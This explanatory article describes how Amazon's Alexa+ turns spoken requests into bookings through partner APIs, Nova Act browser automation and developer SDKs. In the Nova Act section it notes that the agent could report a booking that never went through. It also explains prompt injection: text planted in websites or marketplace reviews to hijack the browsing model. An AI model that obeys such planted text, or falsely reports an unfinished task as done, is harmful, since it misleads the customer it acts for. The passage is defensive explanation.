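# How Alexa+ carries out tasks: rides, repairs and other actions at its US launch

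## What Amazon launched in February 2026 and what it promised

On 4 February 2026 Amazon opened Alexa+ to every customer in the United States. Alexa+ is the successor to Alexa, the voice assistant introduced in 2014 and best known from Amazon's Echo smart speakers. Like ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, it runs on large language models (LLMs), programs trained on very large amounts of text that interpret requests in ordinary words and write replies. After interviewing Daniel Rausch, Amazon's vice president for Alexa and Echo, GeekWire reported on launch day that the company was pitching Alexa+ as able to do things other AI assistants can't. It can order takeout, reserve a table, book a ride or arrange a home repair.

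Amazon's own documents explain much of how these actions work. Accounts from people who tried the assistant are better evidence of how reliable the actions are, and the date of each trial matters because Amazon kept changing the product between March 2025 and late 2026.

### From the unveiling to the launch

Amazon unveiled Alexa+ on 26 February 2025, more than a year after it teased a rebuilt Alexa. Fortune (2025) described a series of delays during which Amazon fell behind ChatGPT and Gemini. Amazon said Alexa+ would cost $20 a month but be free for members of Prime, its paid membership for shipping, streaming and other benefits. A limited number of customers would get access in March.

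This trial period, which Amazon called Early Access, lasted almost a year and expanded in steps. At first people had to join a waiting list or buy one of the newer Echo devices, according to TechRepublic's *Amazon Expands Alexa+ AI Assistant to All US Users After Yearlong Rollout* (2026). By July 2025 Amazon counted millions of users, and access was free even without Prime, Fortune (2025) reported. In December Panos Panay, who runs Amazon's devices business, told Fortune (2025) that the people still on the waiting list were getting access that week, and the magazine added that anyone with an Echo could now get it. Amazon still would not commit to an end date. Consumer Reports, whose reviewer had received access in October, learned only that the trial would run "through at least January 2026".

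Amazon began upgrading Prime members automatically in mid-January, according to Android Authority's *Amazon users now have three ways to access Alexa Plus*. So tens of millions of people had already joined by launch day, by Amazon's count, and Tom's Guide's *Alexa+ now available for everyone* called "Early Access" "a bit of a misnomer". The launch mostly changed the terms of access. Users no longer needed an invitation or an Echo, and people without Prime now had to pay for the full product. A review from autumn 2025 therefore describes a product that millions of households were already using, though Amazon was still changing it.

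### What the language models changed

People used the old Alexa mainly to set timers, play music, check the weather and control lights. It worked from set phrases. Amazon's guide for outside developers, *Create the Interaction Model for Your Skill*, explains how this worked for a "skill", the old Alexa's equivalent of an app. The developer listed the skill's "intents", the actions it could perform. For each intent, the developer wrote sample utterances, the phrases a customer was likely to say, and marked the blanks, or "slots", that the customer would fill. A weather skill might have an intent for the forecast, a slot for the city, and a handful of phrases for asking about the weather there. Alexa matched what it heard to an intent and passed the contents of the slots to the skill.

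This design is sensible for timers but handles unanticipated requests badly. Because each phrase leads to one intent, it also has no obvious way to handle a sentence that asks for two things. Customers adapted by learning which phrases worked in their own homes. Engadget's *Alexa+ preview* describes these stilted, carefully enunciated phrases, which some call "Alexa speak" and which vary between households. The reviewer silenced an alarm with "Alexa, stop", while her best friend said "Alexa, off".

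A language model interprets requests, so customers don't have to find the right wording. Amazon says in *Conversations with Alexa+* that they don't need to memorise commands and can follow up without repeating the wake word. If a request leaves something out, Alexa+ is supposed to ask for it. For example, it may ask someone who wants help planning a summer trip how many days they have in mind. Alexa+ can also treat a vague remark as a request. The example in Amazon's *Controlling Your Smart Home with Alexa+* is "It's dark in this room", to which Alexa+ responds by adjusting the lights.

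But a language model on its own only produces text, so to reserve a table, Alexa+ has to connect to the computers of whoever takes the reservation. It usually does this through an API (application programming interface), a defined way for one program to request something from another, such as a fare or a car booking. Amazon's partners for these tasks are Uber for rides, OpenTable for restaurants and, for repairs, Thumbtack, an online marketplace for local tradespeople. Amazon groups the APIs and the instructions for each kind of task into what it calls "experts". The industry calls an assistant "agentic" when it takes actions like these for its user, rather than only answering as a plain chatbot does.

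Many of the connections are older than Alexa+. Rausch told GeekWire that Amazon had spent a decade building thousands of integrations with devices and services. Alexa+ adds a language model that works out which integration a loosely worded request calls for and supplies the details. Amazon uses models from its own Nova family and from Anthropic, which makes Claude.

Alexa+ can therefore understand a request perfectly and still fail to book a table, because the restaurant isn't on OpenTable or the customer never connected an account. It can also pass on the wrong time or address while replying fluently and confidently. In a post on the technology behind Alexa+, Amazon lists the unpredictability of language models among its biggest challenges. Early reviews often praise how naturally Alexa+ talks, but this is weak evidence about whether it can be trusted with an errand.

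### Three ways to get it

In its launch post, which it revised on 1 September 2026 to describe the tiers better, Amazon (2026) offers US customers three options.

| Option | Price | Where it works | Limit on use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alexa+ with Prime | No charge beyond the Prime membership | Alexa devices, the Alexa.com website and the Alexa app, for the whole household | None |
| Alexa+ subscription | $19.99 a month | The same | None |
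| Alexa+ chat | Free | Alexa.com and the Alexa app, as text | A cap that Amazon does not specify |

A standalone Alexa+ subscription costs more than the Prime membership that includes it. Prime is $15 a month, according to Engadget's *Alexa+ is now available nationwide*, or $139 a year, according to TechRepublic, while a year of Alexa+ alone costs about $240. GeekWire suggests that Amazon doesn't expect many standalone subscribers and set the price mainly to show Prime members what they are getting. That seems right, since the full Alexa+ is in practice a Prime benefit. GeekWire cites an estimate that Prime has more than 200 million US members.

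Amazon does not plainly state whether someone on the free chat can order an Uber or book a plumber. On launch day, it described the free version as a text chat for quick answers, planning, research and exploring new topics, according to a passage quoted in Thurrott's *Alexa+ is Now Generally Available in the US*. None of those uses involves a partner company. Neowin's *Amazon takes on ChatGPT as Alexa+ rolls out to all U.S. users* likewise reports that Amazon promised the "full set" of capabilities to Prime members and a text-based trial to everyone else.

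Other statements suggest the opposite. Tom's Guide reports that Amazon said the free tier has all the features of the paid one, with limits only on where and how much people use it. Amazon also writes in its current launch post, after describing the tiers, that Alexa+ can help customers "book reservations", among other things, however they access it.

Amazon's support material doesn't make clear which tasks the free version can carry out. *General Questions about Alexa+* calls the free version "limited", which could refer to its features or only to the amount of use. *Alexa+ at your fingertips*, which invites people to try Alexa+ free in a browser, mentions "booking services" without tying this to a tier. On this evidence, free accounts can probably make restaurant reservations. That they can also book rides and repairs is a guess based on what Amazon told Tom's Guide, which describes no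 test of its own. Anyone who wants to order a ride by speaking to an Echo needs Prime or the subscription in any case, because Amazon offers no free version on those speakers.

Since 19 August 2026, US owners of eligible Fire TV devices (Amazon's streaming sticks and televisions) have also been able to get Alexa+ free without Prime, as TechRepublic's *Amazon Makes Alexa+ Free on Fire TV* (2026) reports. Amazon's announcement lists what they can do with it, such as searching for films by description, viewing a doorbell camera or locking a door. It also lists what still requires Prime or the subscription, including the automated household sequences Amazon calls Routines. Rides, food orders and repairs appear on neither list.

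Outside the US, Amazon opened Alexa+ to all Canadians in June 2026, according to Quintet's *Amazon Just Opened Alexa+ to All Canadians. Here’s What’s Changed* (2026). By late July, Amazon was running Early Access in Brazil, Mexico and six European countries, including the UK. Australia followed in August. Early Access began in India in September, according to GadgetBond's *Amazon launches Alexa+ in India* (2026), and in Japan on 29 October, according to ケータイ Watch's *アマゾン「Alexa+」、提供開始 月額3000円でプライム会員は無料* (2026). Features vary by region, so a task that works in the US may not be available in other countries.

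### What Amazon said Alexa+ would do

The launch post lists four kinds of errands: ordering takeout, finding restaurants and reserving tables, booking rides, and scheduling services such as home repairs. In each case, someone outside Amazon commits to something, as when a kitchen starts cooking or a driver sets off. When the old Alexa played the wrong song, the customer said "stop" and lost a few seconds. If a car goes to the wrong address, the customer can lose the fare and miss an appointment, so an error rate that people tolerate in a music player may be unacceptable for these errands.

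Amazon doesn't promise this kind of task with every company it names in its publicity. In the post unveiling Alexa+, Amazon (2025) names Grubhub and Uber Eats for ordering food and OpenTable for reservations. It also names Ticketmaster, but promises only that Alexa+ will remind the customer when tickets go on sale.

Amazon also promised that customers could make compound requests, which ask for several things at once. Its smart-home instructions give the example of turning on the lights in two rooms and opening the blinds. In a more ambitious example, from the post on the technology, a customer asks Alexa+ to reserve lunch at a favourite restaurant and share the plan with a friend. According to Amazon, Alexa+ makes the reservation and then sends the text message by combining calls to more than one API. The lights can still come on if the blinds jam, but the message to the friend depends on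 the booking. There is no plan to share until the restaurant has a table, and a mistake about the time would carry over into the text.

Alexa+ can also help without a new request each time. Customers can set up some of this help in advance. Alexa+ can work with cameras from Ring, Amazon's home-security brand, to send alerts about unusual patterns, though Ring's features require a further subscription. It can also add dates to the family calendar from a school schedule that a parent has emailed to it. Amazon's unveiling post describes unprompted help too, such as suggesting an early start when traffic is heavy or mentioning that a gift the customer wanted to buy is on sale. The July 2026 version also offers to automate routine purchases. This is riskier than making suggestions, which the customer can easily ignore, because it spends money when the customer may not be paying attention.

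Amazon's boldest promise, in the same post, was that Alexa+ would get a broken oven repaired with "no need to supervise or intervene". It would navigate the web by itself, use Thumbtack to find a suitable repairer, log in, arrange the repair and report back when it had finished. This goes well beyond scheduling a repair with Alexa+ step by step, where the customer might check the price and time along the way. It also requires the assistant to operate a website designed for people rather than call an API. Amazon revised the post on 21 July 2026, more than five months after the US launch, but the passage about the oven was still in the future tense, perhaps because nobody had updated it. In the launch post, which describes what customers can do now, Amazon claims only that they can schedule the repair.

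## How Alexa+ turns a spoken request into an action

When someone tells an Echo, "Alexa, get me a ride to the mall," Alexa+ has to turn those words into a request that a ride company's computers accept, with a pickup point, an exact destination and a type of car. The fullest public account of how it does this is a December 2025 talk at AWS re:Invent, the annual conference of Amazon's cloud business. Sai Rupanagudi, who leads the product team for Alexa's AI, explained what the company wanted, and Luu Tran, an engineer, described the problems that came up.

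Kazuya posted two versions of a machine-generated transcript of the talk, one of them in *AWS re:Invent 2025*. Both contain errors. For example, Rupanagudi's camera points at a dog's food bowl in one and at a "football field" in the other. But they agree on the engineering, except for one disputed word discussed below. The outline is also supported by a February 2025 post in which Amazon describes a choice among several models and a tension between accuracy and speed. Tran's more surprising findings, about what to give the model as input, rest mainly on the talk.

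The table breaks the request into seven steps and includes illustrative failures. It is based on the talk and on documentation for companies that want to connect to Alexa+. Amazon updated that documentation in July 2026, so some details may have differed at the February launch.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out | What failure might look like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | Sound from the microphones | The words "get me a ride to the mall" | "Mall" becomes "hall" |
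| Loading of context | The identity of the device and the account | Location, time zone, linked services, recent conversation | An address from before the customer moved |
| Routing | The words, the context and a list of experts | The ride-booking expert | Alexa+ recites the mall's opening hours |
| Choice of API | The expert's list of APIs | A fare lookup or a booking | Alexa+ tracks an old ride when it should price a new one |
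| Filling of parameters | The words, the context and the customer's answers | Pickup address, drop-off address, type of car | The wrong mall |
| The call | The completed request | Fares, an order number or an error | The ride company's server returns nothing |
| The reply | The returned data | A spoken sentence and, on some devices, a picture | Alexa+ announces a car that nobody booked |

Alexa+ starts some of these steps before earlier ones have finished. To arrange a single ride, it also goes through the last four steps more than once, first to look up fares and then to book.

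### What the model needs to know

Alexa+ first turns speech into text. The newest Echo devices do part of the speech processing on their own chips, according to AWS's *Next-Generation Personal Assistant*.

A language model has no information about a particular household unless the system includes it in the prompt, the text the model receives with each request. The Alexa+ prompt contains general instructions, a list of the available experts, and context such as the customer's devices and earlier conversations. Without the right context, the model may make things up. Tran gave the example of a model that invents 67 speakers in a home that has five, then "plays" music on one that doesn't exist. When booking a ride, the model might invent a plausible address.

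The model needs a list of the home's lights to turn them on, but Tran said the same list made mistakes more likely when the customer asked for music. So the system has to predict which facts will matter before it has fully interpreted the request.

### Routing, APIs and parameters

The model first picks the expert that should handle the request. Amazon tells developers that it keeps a registry of what each connected service can do, and that the model decides when to use each one based on the customer's intent. The choice isn't always obvious. In the talk's main example, a customer asks to be told if nobody has fed the dog by noon, and the notification, reminder or calendar expert could handle that.

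Amazon says in *Ride Booking Category Add-ons* that Alexa+ can route "I want a ride" to a ride company even if the customer doesn't name one. As of July 2026, choosing the company based on the customer's linked accounts, preferences and past use was still "coming soon".

Tran thought routing was probably the most important and most difficult step, because mistakes there are so hard to recover from. The later steps can only choose from what the selected expert offers, so if the ride request goes to the calendar expert, Alexa+ can at best add the mall trip to the calendar. A wrong address is easier to fix, since the customer may notice it before confirming the trip.

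After routing, the model picks one of the expert's APIs and fills in its parameters, the values the API needs to act. For a reminder, these include the time, any condition, how often to repeat it, whom to notify and what the message should be. A customer can supply several parameters in one casual sentence. In All Things Distributed's *Alexa+ gets us a step closer to ambient interfaces* (2025), Amazon's chief technology officer, Werner Vogels, gives the example "I need some rustic white picture frames, around 11 by 17", which Alexa+ turns into a structured search, presumably with separate values for style, colour and size.

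"Get me a ride to the mall" gives only a rough destination. Alexa+ can get some of the missing details from context and asks the customer for the rest. According to Amazon's help page *About Ride Booking with Alexa+*, which uses this same example, the customer can also correct the drop-off address. If a search for the mall finds several places, an Echo with a screen can show their full addresses for the customer to choose from. Amazon provides this dialogue, according to its *Overview of the Category SDK*, so a ride company doesn't have to write its own.

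The ride company can still cause errors. Amazon's *Design Guide* warns partners that if two of their tools (the actions they offer to Alexa+) overlap, Alexa+ may call the wrong one. It also warns them not to list a parameter that their server ignores, because this produces "confidently wrong answers". If a company listed an option for wheelchair-accessible cars before building it, for example, Alexa+ would fill in the option, get back a list of ordinary cars and offer them as accessible. No error message would appear, so the customer would not find out until the car arrived.

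### The call and the reply

Customers have to link a ride account to Alexa+ before they can book a ride, according to Amazon's *How to Book Rides with Alexa+*. For home services, Amazon tells developers that Alexa+ checks permissions and linked accounts before it makes a call.

Alexa+ can then request fares from the ride company, present the options, and book the ride once the customer agrees. That agreement is the last good chance to catch a mistake from an earlier step. If the company's server returns an error, Alexa+ sends a notification to the customer's phone that points to the company's app, so the customer may have to finish the booking themselves.

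The model writes the reply from the data the partner company's server returns, and the company can't script it. If the server returns nothing, the customer gets a generic, confusing error. Amazon says empty results are the most common source of poor responses. For a successful booking, the server should return an order number, which Amazon requires before it will show a confirmation on the screen. Customers using a speaker without a screen get only the spoken reply.

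Tran also described safety checks on the model's inputs and outputs, which the team added because it "just didn't trust the models". These checks probably help little with errands, since a ride booked to the wrong mall contains nothing offensive or harmful and would pass all of them.

### What raised accuracy and what lowered it

The engineers first tried to improve the model's choices by adding examples to the prompt, each pairing something a customer might say with the correct API call. This helped initially, but as bugs turned up and the team added more examples, accuracy fell.

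Tran attributed the problem to the amount of text the model had to process. It followed particular examples too closely and missed other instructions, and sometimes the example that fixed one bug contradicted the example that fixed another. Tran compared the work to squeezing a balloon, because fixing smart-home requests would cause trouble elsewhere. The problem seems to have been an old one. In *Leaked Amazon documents identify critical flaws in the delayed AI reboot*, Del Rey (2024) described employees' complaints that the model's overall performance sometimes got worse when separate teams, such as Alexa Home and Alexa Music, tuned it for their own purposes.

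The team eventually removed many of the examples. Redesigning the APIs worked better because it made each one's purpose clear without an example. Even a correct instruction could do harm if it was superfluous. Tran said that telling the model to use an API named "create reminder" for creating reminders lowers accuracy.

Amazon's advice to partners fits these findings. The company recommends one tool for each thing a customer might want, with a short description of when to call it. But Tran gave no figures for any of the effects and stressed that the early models were less capable than those available by late 2025. Newer models might therefore handle prompts that overloaded the early ones.

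### How small errors add up

Tran said that errors compound in a system with so many steps, and some arithmetic shows how quickly. The numbers here are illustrative and don't come from Amazon. Take a request that passes through five steps, each of which goes right 98% of the time. If the failures are independent and nobody corrects them, the chance that the whole request succeeds is

0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 = 0.98⁵ ≈ 0.90

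About one request in ten fails, although each step fails one time in fifty. If each step succeeded 95% of the time, about 77% of requests would succeed. For 99% of requests to succeed, each step would have to succeed about 99.8% of the time.

The true rate for rides could be better than such a calculation suggests, because customers catch some errors before they confirm. Failures may also cluster in the same requests, such as those from a noisy kitchen, which leaves more of the other requests without errors. But the rate could also be worse, because a ride involves more than five steps. The model has to choose an API and fill in parameters for the fare, then do both again for the booking.

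### Why speed is hard

Rupanagudi said that Alexa+ has a couple of seconds at most to acknowledge a request. People who ask for the lights expect them to come on almost immediately, while people typing to a chatbot can watch the answer appear and will tolerate a pause.

In 2024 the new Alexa was too slow. Del Rey, who obtained internal documents for Fortune, quoted a memo from that November in which Amazon employees called latency, the delay between a request and the response, "a critical issue requiring significant improvements". Testers had rated their satisfaction with the assistant at 4.57 out of 7, against a target of 5.5, and Amazon had missed at least three target dates for announcing it that year. Latency was only one of several complaints. The documents describe a prototype, so they don't show how fast Alexa+ was at its launch, but they explain why the engineers put so much work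 into speed.

Most of the delay comes from the language model, which processes and generates text in tokens (words or pieces of words). It can process a prompt's tokens together, but it has to generate its answer one token at a time, because each new token depends on the ones before it. Tran said that an output token took multiple orders of magnitude longer than an input token, at least with the models Amazon was using. That is at least a hundred times as long, so processing a 1,000-token prompt would take no longer than generating a ten-token answer.

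Models often choose better if they first write out their reasoning, a technique known as chain of thought. For the ride, this might be a few sentences about what the customer wants and which expert seems right, but the customer has to wait while the model writes them. The team used written reasoning during development, when it helped engineers see why the model had gone wrong. Tran advised against leaving it on in the live product, so Amazon was giving up some possible accuracy for speed.

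The engineers also tried more traditional methods:

- **Prefetching** means fetching information before anyone needs it. When the customer says "Alexa", the system looks up the device, its time zone and the account before the next word arrives.
- **Streaming** means starting on a request before it is complete. The words "let me know when" are enough to start looking for an expert that handles reminders.
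- **Parallel calls** are API calls that run at the same time because neither needs the other's result. Alexa+ could, for instance, look up the mall's address while it checks for a linked ride account.

These gains soon ran out, and the team turned to the model itself. Much of the prompt, including the instructions and the list of experts, is the same for every request, so the system uses prompt caching to save the model's work on that part and reuse it. Prompt caching is now a standard feature, but Tran said that Amazon had to invent it with AWS and its model suppliers.

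This kind of cache helps only up to the first token that differs, so the stable text has to come before the changing text. Long identifiers limit caching because they differ from customer to customer, so the system replaces them with something shorter on the way in and restores them on the way out. Order also affects accuracy, because models give somewhat more weight to instructions near the end of the prompt. An important permanent rule therefore belongs at the beginning for speed and at the end for accuracy.

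Speculative execution sends the routing question to a small, fast model and a larger, more accurate one at the same time. The system starts acting on the fast model's answer. If the larger model gives the same answer, the system has saved some time; if not, it discards the early work. Tran added that the early calls must be harmless or easy to undo. For example, Alexa+ could safely look up a fare before the larger model answers, but it shouldn't order a car that early.

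By far the biggest gain came from calling the model less often. The engineers combined sequences of small APIs into a few larger ones, so the model had fewer choices to make. This may also improve accuracy, if each combined choice is no harder than the separate ones. In the illustration, reducing five steps to three, each with a 98% success rate, raises the overall success rate from 90% to 94%.

Alexa+ also needs the ride company to answer quickly. Amazon now requires services that connect through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for offering tools to language models, to respond in under half a second.

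### Which models do the work

A language model can respond differently each time it gets the same request, which is welcome when someone says "I'm bored" but not when they book a ticket. As the engineers tuned Alexa+ for accuracy and speed, it became more robotic, and they had to restore some of the variety. Tran called this balance "incredibly challenging" because customers want Alexa+ to be as predictable as a light switch for some requests and more like a companion for others.

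Amazon uses more than 70 models in Alexa+, Alexa vice president Rausch said in *Amazon Rethinks Alexa for the LLM Era*, an article on the website of the Association for Advancing Automation, a trade group. Amazon trains and adjusts them for different tasks, and some aren't language models. Rausch told Engadget that language models are "not the only thing answering the question" (*Amazon's generative AI vision for Alexa is appealing, but unproven*).

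Besides choosing an expert, the system has to choose a model. Amazon says it matches each request with the best model for the task, weighing accuracy against speed. Tran said computing capacity and cost matter too. The models run on Bedrock, Amazon's cloud service for models from several companies, which lets engineers swap the model behind a task while Alexa+ is running. The system could also send every request to several models and keep the best or fastest answer, but this uses a lot of computing power, so the team combines several methods.

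Simple requests, such as Tran's example of "Alexa, stop", don't need a language model. Tran almost certainly also said that answering questions about a school schedule a parent has emailed to Alexa+ is a job for a smaller purpose-built model. One transcript has "is" and the other has "isn't", but Tran had just pointed out how many tokens it would take to feed the whole document to a language model, and went on to say that the team trains lots of these smaller models.

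A ride request needs more interpretation than "stop", so a language model probably handles most of it. Neither Tran nor Rausch said whether that model is one of Amazon's Nova models or Anthropic's Claude, and the answer may have changed during 2026. In July, TechNews' *亞馬遜重整 Alexa+ 架構，逐漸用自家模型取代 Anthropic Claude 以壓低 AI 支出* (2026) summarised internal documents from late 2025 and early 2026 that Business Insider had obtained. According to them, Amazon was relying less on Claude and more on its own models to cut costs. It was also using more caching and predetermined kinds of response, which would reduce how many requests need a model to work out a new answer. AWS was still naming both Nova and Claude in July.

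By then, Amazon had begun to retire most of its flagship Nova models, including Premier and Omni, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Amazon Winds Down Most Flagship AI Models in Strategy Overhaul* (2026), which also drew on Business Insider. *Amazon winds down most of its Nova AI models* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company would focus on one new frontier model, due at re:Invent in the autumn. The effect on Alexa+ is hard to judge. Premier or Omni might have helped book rides, but Reel and Canvas, two other retired models, probably did not, because they generate video and images.

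OpenAI's models are another possibility. The day after the US launch, Fortune (2026) noted that The Information had reported talks about using them in Alexa. On 27 February, OpenAI (2026) announced that it and Amazon would develop customised models for Amazon's customer-facing applications. Axios' *Amazon's OpenAI deal could reshape how you shop — eventually* (2026) reports that Amazon wouldn't specify which applications.

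Amazon made a string of announcements at re:Invent in December 2026. Herrera (2026), in *Why Amazon isn’t done with AI models yet*, took them as a sign that the company still wants to do more than supply infrastructure for other companies' AI. Amazon also introduced an open model called Ergo that week (PYMNTS, *Amazon Enters the Open Model Race With Ergo*, 2026). It is unclear whether Ergo will have any role in Alexa+.

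## How outside companies connect to Alexa+, and which ones have

To book a restaurant table or a ride, Alexa+ needs access to the systems of the company that provides it. When Amazon unveiled the assistant in February 2025, it offered companies three ways to give that access: their APIs, their websites, or their own AI agents. Amazon's current developer pages describe a different set of tools. Several of the companies it has named were still planning their services in July 2026.

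### The three routes announced in February 2025

Each route had its own software development kit (SDK), a package of tools for programmers. Yoshitake (2025) described all three in *Introducing AI-native SDKs for Alexa+*, posted on Amazon's developer blog the day Alexa+ was unveiled.

The Action SDK was for companies that already had APIs outsiders could use. The company provides the API, and Alexa+ works out when to call it and with what parameters. Amazon started with dining and entertainment reservations, home services, and local activities and events. If a partner company later renames a field or withdraws a function, calls fail until someone updates the connection. These failures are fairly easy to spot because the server returns an error. A change in what a field means is harder to catch, such as when a price stops including tax.

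The Web Action SDK was for companies without a full set of public APIs. The company defines the tasks that customers can complete on its existing website and the steps for each. Alexa+ then works through the site for the customer. Yoshitake's example is finding a highly rated plumber who is free at the weekend, scheduling the repair and paying for it. Thumbtack's chief executive, Marco Zappacosta, said that Amazon's "AI website orchestration", together with Thumbtack's own partner platform, had helped it get to market faster. Websites change often, however, and redesigning a booking form for human visitors can easily stop software from working with it.

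The Multi-Agent SDK, then only a preview, was for companies with their own AI agents. Alexa+ passes the request to the company's agent, which does the specialised work. Engadget reported that at the unveiling, Rausch had Alexa+ work with Suno, a music-generating service, on a country-style song about bodega cats. He also said the SDK could connect Alexa+ to agents such as customer-service chatbots, but he named no companies.

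This route requires the most work from the company, which has to build and run an agent, while Amazon's kit handles the coordination. It probably also makes changes hardest to detect, because an agent that replies in ordinary language has no fixed format to break. After an update, it could give worse answers without causing any error.

Many of Alexa's older connections needed none of these kits. Amazon rebuilt its interfaces for music and smart-home devices internally but left the side that outside developers use unchanged, so a service like Spotify carried over. Developers of other skills had to ask Amazon to consider them for Alexa+. The connections that carried over help explain how Amazon can say that Alexa+ works with tens of thousands of services and devices when only a handful of companies can carry out an errand.

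### How a model operates a website

The website route depends on a model that can use a browser. Amazon unveiled its model, Nova Act, in March 2025 and made it generally available on 2 December, according to SiliconANGLE's *Amazon rolls out Nova Act for AI browser agents* (2025).

AWS's *Amazon Nova Act* (2025) describes how Nova Act carries out a task on a website. Suppose it has to find a plumber for Saturday on a booking site. The software opens the site, takes a screenshot and sends it to the model with the instruction. The model writes out reasoning about what the screenshot shows and what to do next, then produces an action, such as clicking on the date field. After an automatic safety check, a browser-control tool called Playwright performs the click. The software takes another screenshot, which now shows a calendar, and the model produces the next action. The cycle repeats until the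 model judges that the task is complete.

An API could do the same job in one request, with Saturday's date as a parameter. On the website, the model has to find the calendar, select the date, close any pop-up and read the results from a screenshot. AWS allows up to 100 steps per task and 30 minutes per browser session. A task with dozens of steps would be too slow for a conversation but could suit a background errand, which is how Amazon presented the oven repair. Because the model determines when the task is finished, it could also report a booking that never went through.

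Nova Act should handle changes to a site better than older automation that followed a fixed script. In Amazon's *Building AI agents that actually work*, the head of Sola Systems, a company that automates business processes, recalls that earlier automations "broke every time something updated". 1Password, which makes a password manager, got a single prompt to work across hundreds of websites. So a button that moves may cause no trouble. But AWS warns that the model has no built-in knowledge of every site's layout or of changes to it. The same prompt can also lead to different actions if, say, a pop-up appears at a different moment. If a redesign adds a step only the customer can complete, such as entering a code sent to their phone, the model has to stop and request the customer's help.

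A website can also contain a prompt injection attack, which is text planted in the hope that the model will follow it as an instruction. AWS has trained Nova Act to resist these attacks but doesn't guarantee that it will resist all of them, and it advises developers to restrict the model to approved sites. An assistant confined to one marketplace is therefore safer than one that searches the open web for a repairer, although strangers write the marketplace's profiles and reviews and could plant instructions there too.

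### Nova Act's success rates

The first scores Amazon published for Nova Act mostly measured single actions. In its post introducing the model, Amazon reported 93.9% on a test of following instructions about text on a web page, such as setting a font size, and 87.9% on a similar test with icons and other visual elements. The model scored 80.5% on a broader test of page elements. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's browser-operating model did worse on the first two tests and slightly better on the third. Amazon ran all these comparisons itself.

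A model is much less likely to complete a whole task than a single action. If a task took ten actions, each with a 93.9% chance of success, and the model never recovered from a mistake, it would finish the task only about 53% of the time (0.939¹⁰ ≈ 0.53). This estimate is pessimistic because the model gets the result of each action and can try again, but it falls within the 30% to 60% success rate that Amazon gave for the best models of the time on complete browser tasks.

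Amazon also wrote in the post that agents with broad goals "still require constant human hovering and supervision". A month earlier, it had promised that Alexa+ could arrange an oven repair without supervision. In the post, it said nobody would need to watch each action if developers divided tasks into small, dependable commands. Partners using the Web Action SDK did something similar when they defined the steps on their sites.

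By December 2025, Amazon had announced that Nova Act was 90% reliable on complete browser workflows built by early customers, such as updating a customer's record in a company's sales software (Amazon, 2025). Amazon had by then trained the model through trial and error in replicas of real tools, including travel sites.

Amazon measured Nova Act's 90% success rate in other companies' workflows, so it is not a success rate for Alexa+. Even at 90%, one attempt in ten fails. A business that runs the same workflow thousands of times can refine it. A partner such as Thumbtack could do this for a household that needs only one oven repaired and so can't refine the workflow itself.

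### Whether Alexa+ uses Nova Act

In the March 2025 post, Amazon said Nova Act was "already being used in Alexa+" when a service couldn't provide all the necessary APIs, with Thumbtack as the example. Alexa+ was just reaching its first customers at the time.

Later evidence is weaker. When Amazon (2025) revised its unveiling post in July 2026, it still described self-directed browsing in the future tense. Amazon's *Build for Alexa+*, its current page for developers, lists neither the Web Action SDK nor the Multi-Agent SDK. Amazon now has home-service companies connect through APIs. During Early Access, Techyes' *Amazon alexa plus ai agent features hands on* complained that Alexa+ relied on specific partners and "can't just roam the web".

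Nova Act may well have handled Thumbtack requests in 2025, and it may still do some of that work where users can't see it. But there is no good evidence that any current Alexa+ feature uses it.

### What a company builds now

Amazon now calls a company's connection to Alexa+ an add-on. Its current instructions for building one date from July 2026, so they may not describe how the launch partners connected. Amazon's 23 July announcement, *Alexa+ launches new ways to build experiences* (2026), describes the new ways to connect as still in preview. They are open only to companies that Amazon selects.

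The main tool is the Category SDK, which Amazon offers for six kinds of task: food ordering, home services, local booking, restaurant reservations, ride booking and ticketing. Amazon supplies most of what the customer sees and hears, including the dialogue and the screens. It also supplies the memory of the customer's preferences and the links to payments and the calendar. Ticketing includes a seat map, and food ordering includes a cart that updates as the customer talks. The outside company supplies the system that tracks availability and makes the booking, and Amazon gives it two ways to connect that system to Alexa+.

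The older style of connection uses a service provider interface (SPI), a set of functions that Amazon specifies and the partner implements. For restaurants, the functions check availability and create, update or cancel a reservation. When a customer asks for a table for four on Friday, Alexa+ calls the availability function. The partner's code queries its own booking system and returns the free times in Amazon's format. Once the customer chooses a time, Alexa+ calls the function that creates the reservation. A second restaurant service would implement the same functions, so Alexa+ could call both in the same way.

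Amazon's *Choose the proper Alexa+ integration approach* recommends SPIs to companies that have established APIs and need fast responses. With an SPI, a partner that changes its booking system has to update its own translation code, but Alexa+ can keep calling the same functions.

Some companies' APIs can't perform every function on Amazon's list. Amazon's *Create a Category Add-on Using an AI Coding Agent* describes a tool that compares a company's API with each function and can mark it as not feasible. Presumably, a restaurant service might let customers book by voice but not cancel.

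The newer option is the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The company chooses which tools to offer and describes each one in words, and Alexa+ uses the descriptions to decide which to call. This suits companies that already have an MCP server, but the result depends more on how well they designed their tools. Amazon's *Alexa+ MCP Design Guide* gives the example of a customer who asks for a pet-friendly hotel in Austin on certain dates, under $150 and with parking. Amazon wants one search tool that accepts all of these conditions. If the company offers separate tools to list destinations, find hotels and filter them, Alexa+ has to make several calls, which is slower and less reliable.

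Amazon says Alexa+ updates its information about a company's tools only when the company redeploys its add-on. If programmers rename a tool on their server and forget to redeploy, Alexa+ will presumably keep calling it by its old name.

Amazon lists ride booking under MCP and the other five categories, including home services, under SPIs. But Uber rides already worked in 2025, and according to the July 2026 announcement, the first companies will start building with MCP "later this year". Those companies include Lyft but not Uber. Uber almost certainly connected in some other way, so the ride-booking instructions may describe Lyft's future add-on better than Uber's existing one.

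Amazon offers a separate MCP Toolkit for services outside the six categories, such as the meditation app Headspace. These companies can design their own screens, but by default customers have to name the add-on, as in "Alexa, open" followed by its name. Amazon waives this requirement for add-ons that meet a higher quality standard and for those in a category. The guide gives travel planning as an example of a category, but it isn't among the six, so the list was probably still changing.

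Restaurant, food-ordering and local-booking services must also upload a catalogue of the business locations they cover so that customers can find them through Alexa+. Amazon takes about a week to add a new catalogue to live search, and it rejects the whole file if any record fails its checks. A restaurant that has just joined a partner's platform may therefore be bookable on the partner's website but missing from Alexa+.

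Another new component, Amazon Wallet, lets customers pay with a card saved in their Amazon account, so the partner doesn't have to build a checkout for Alexa+.

### Which companies customers can use

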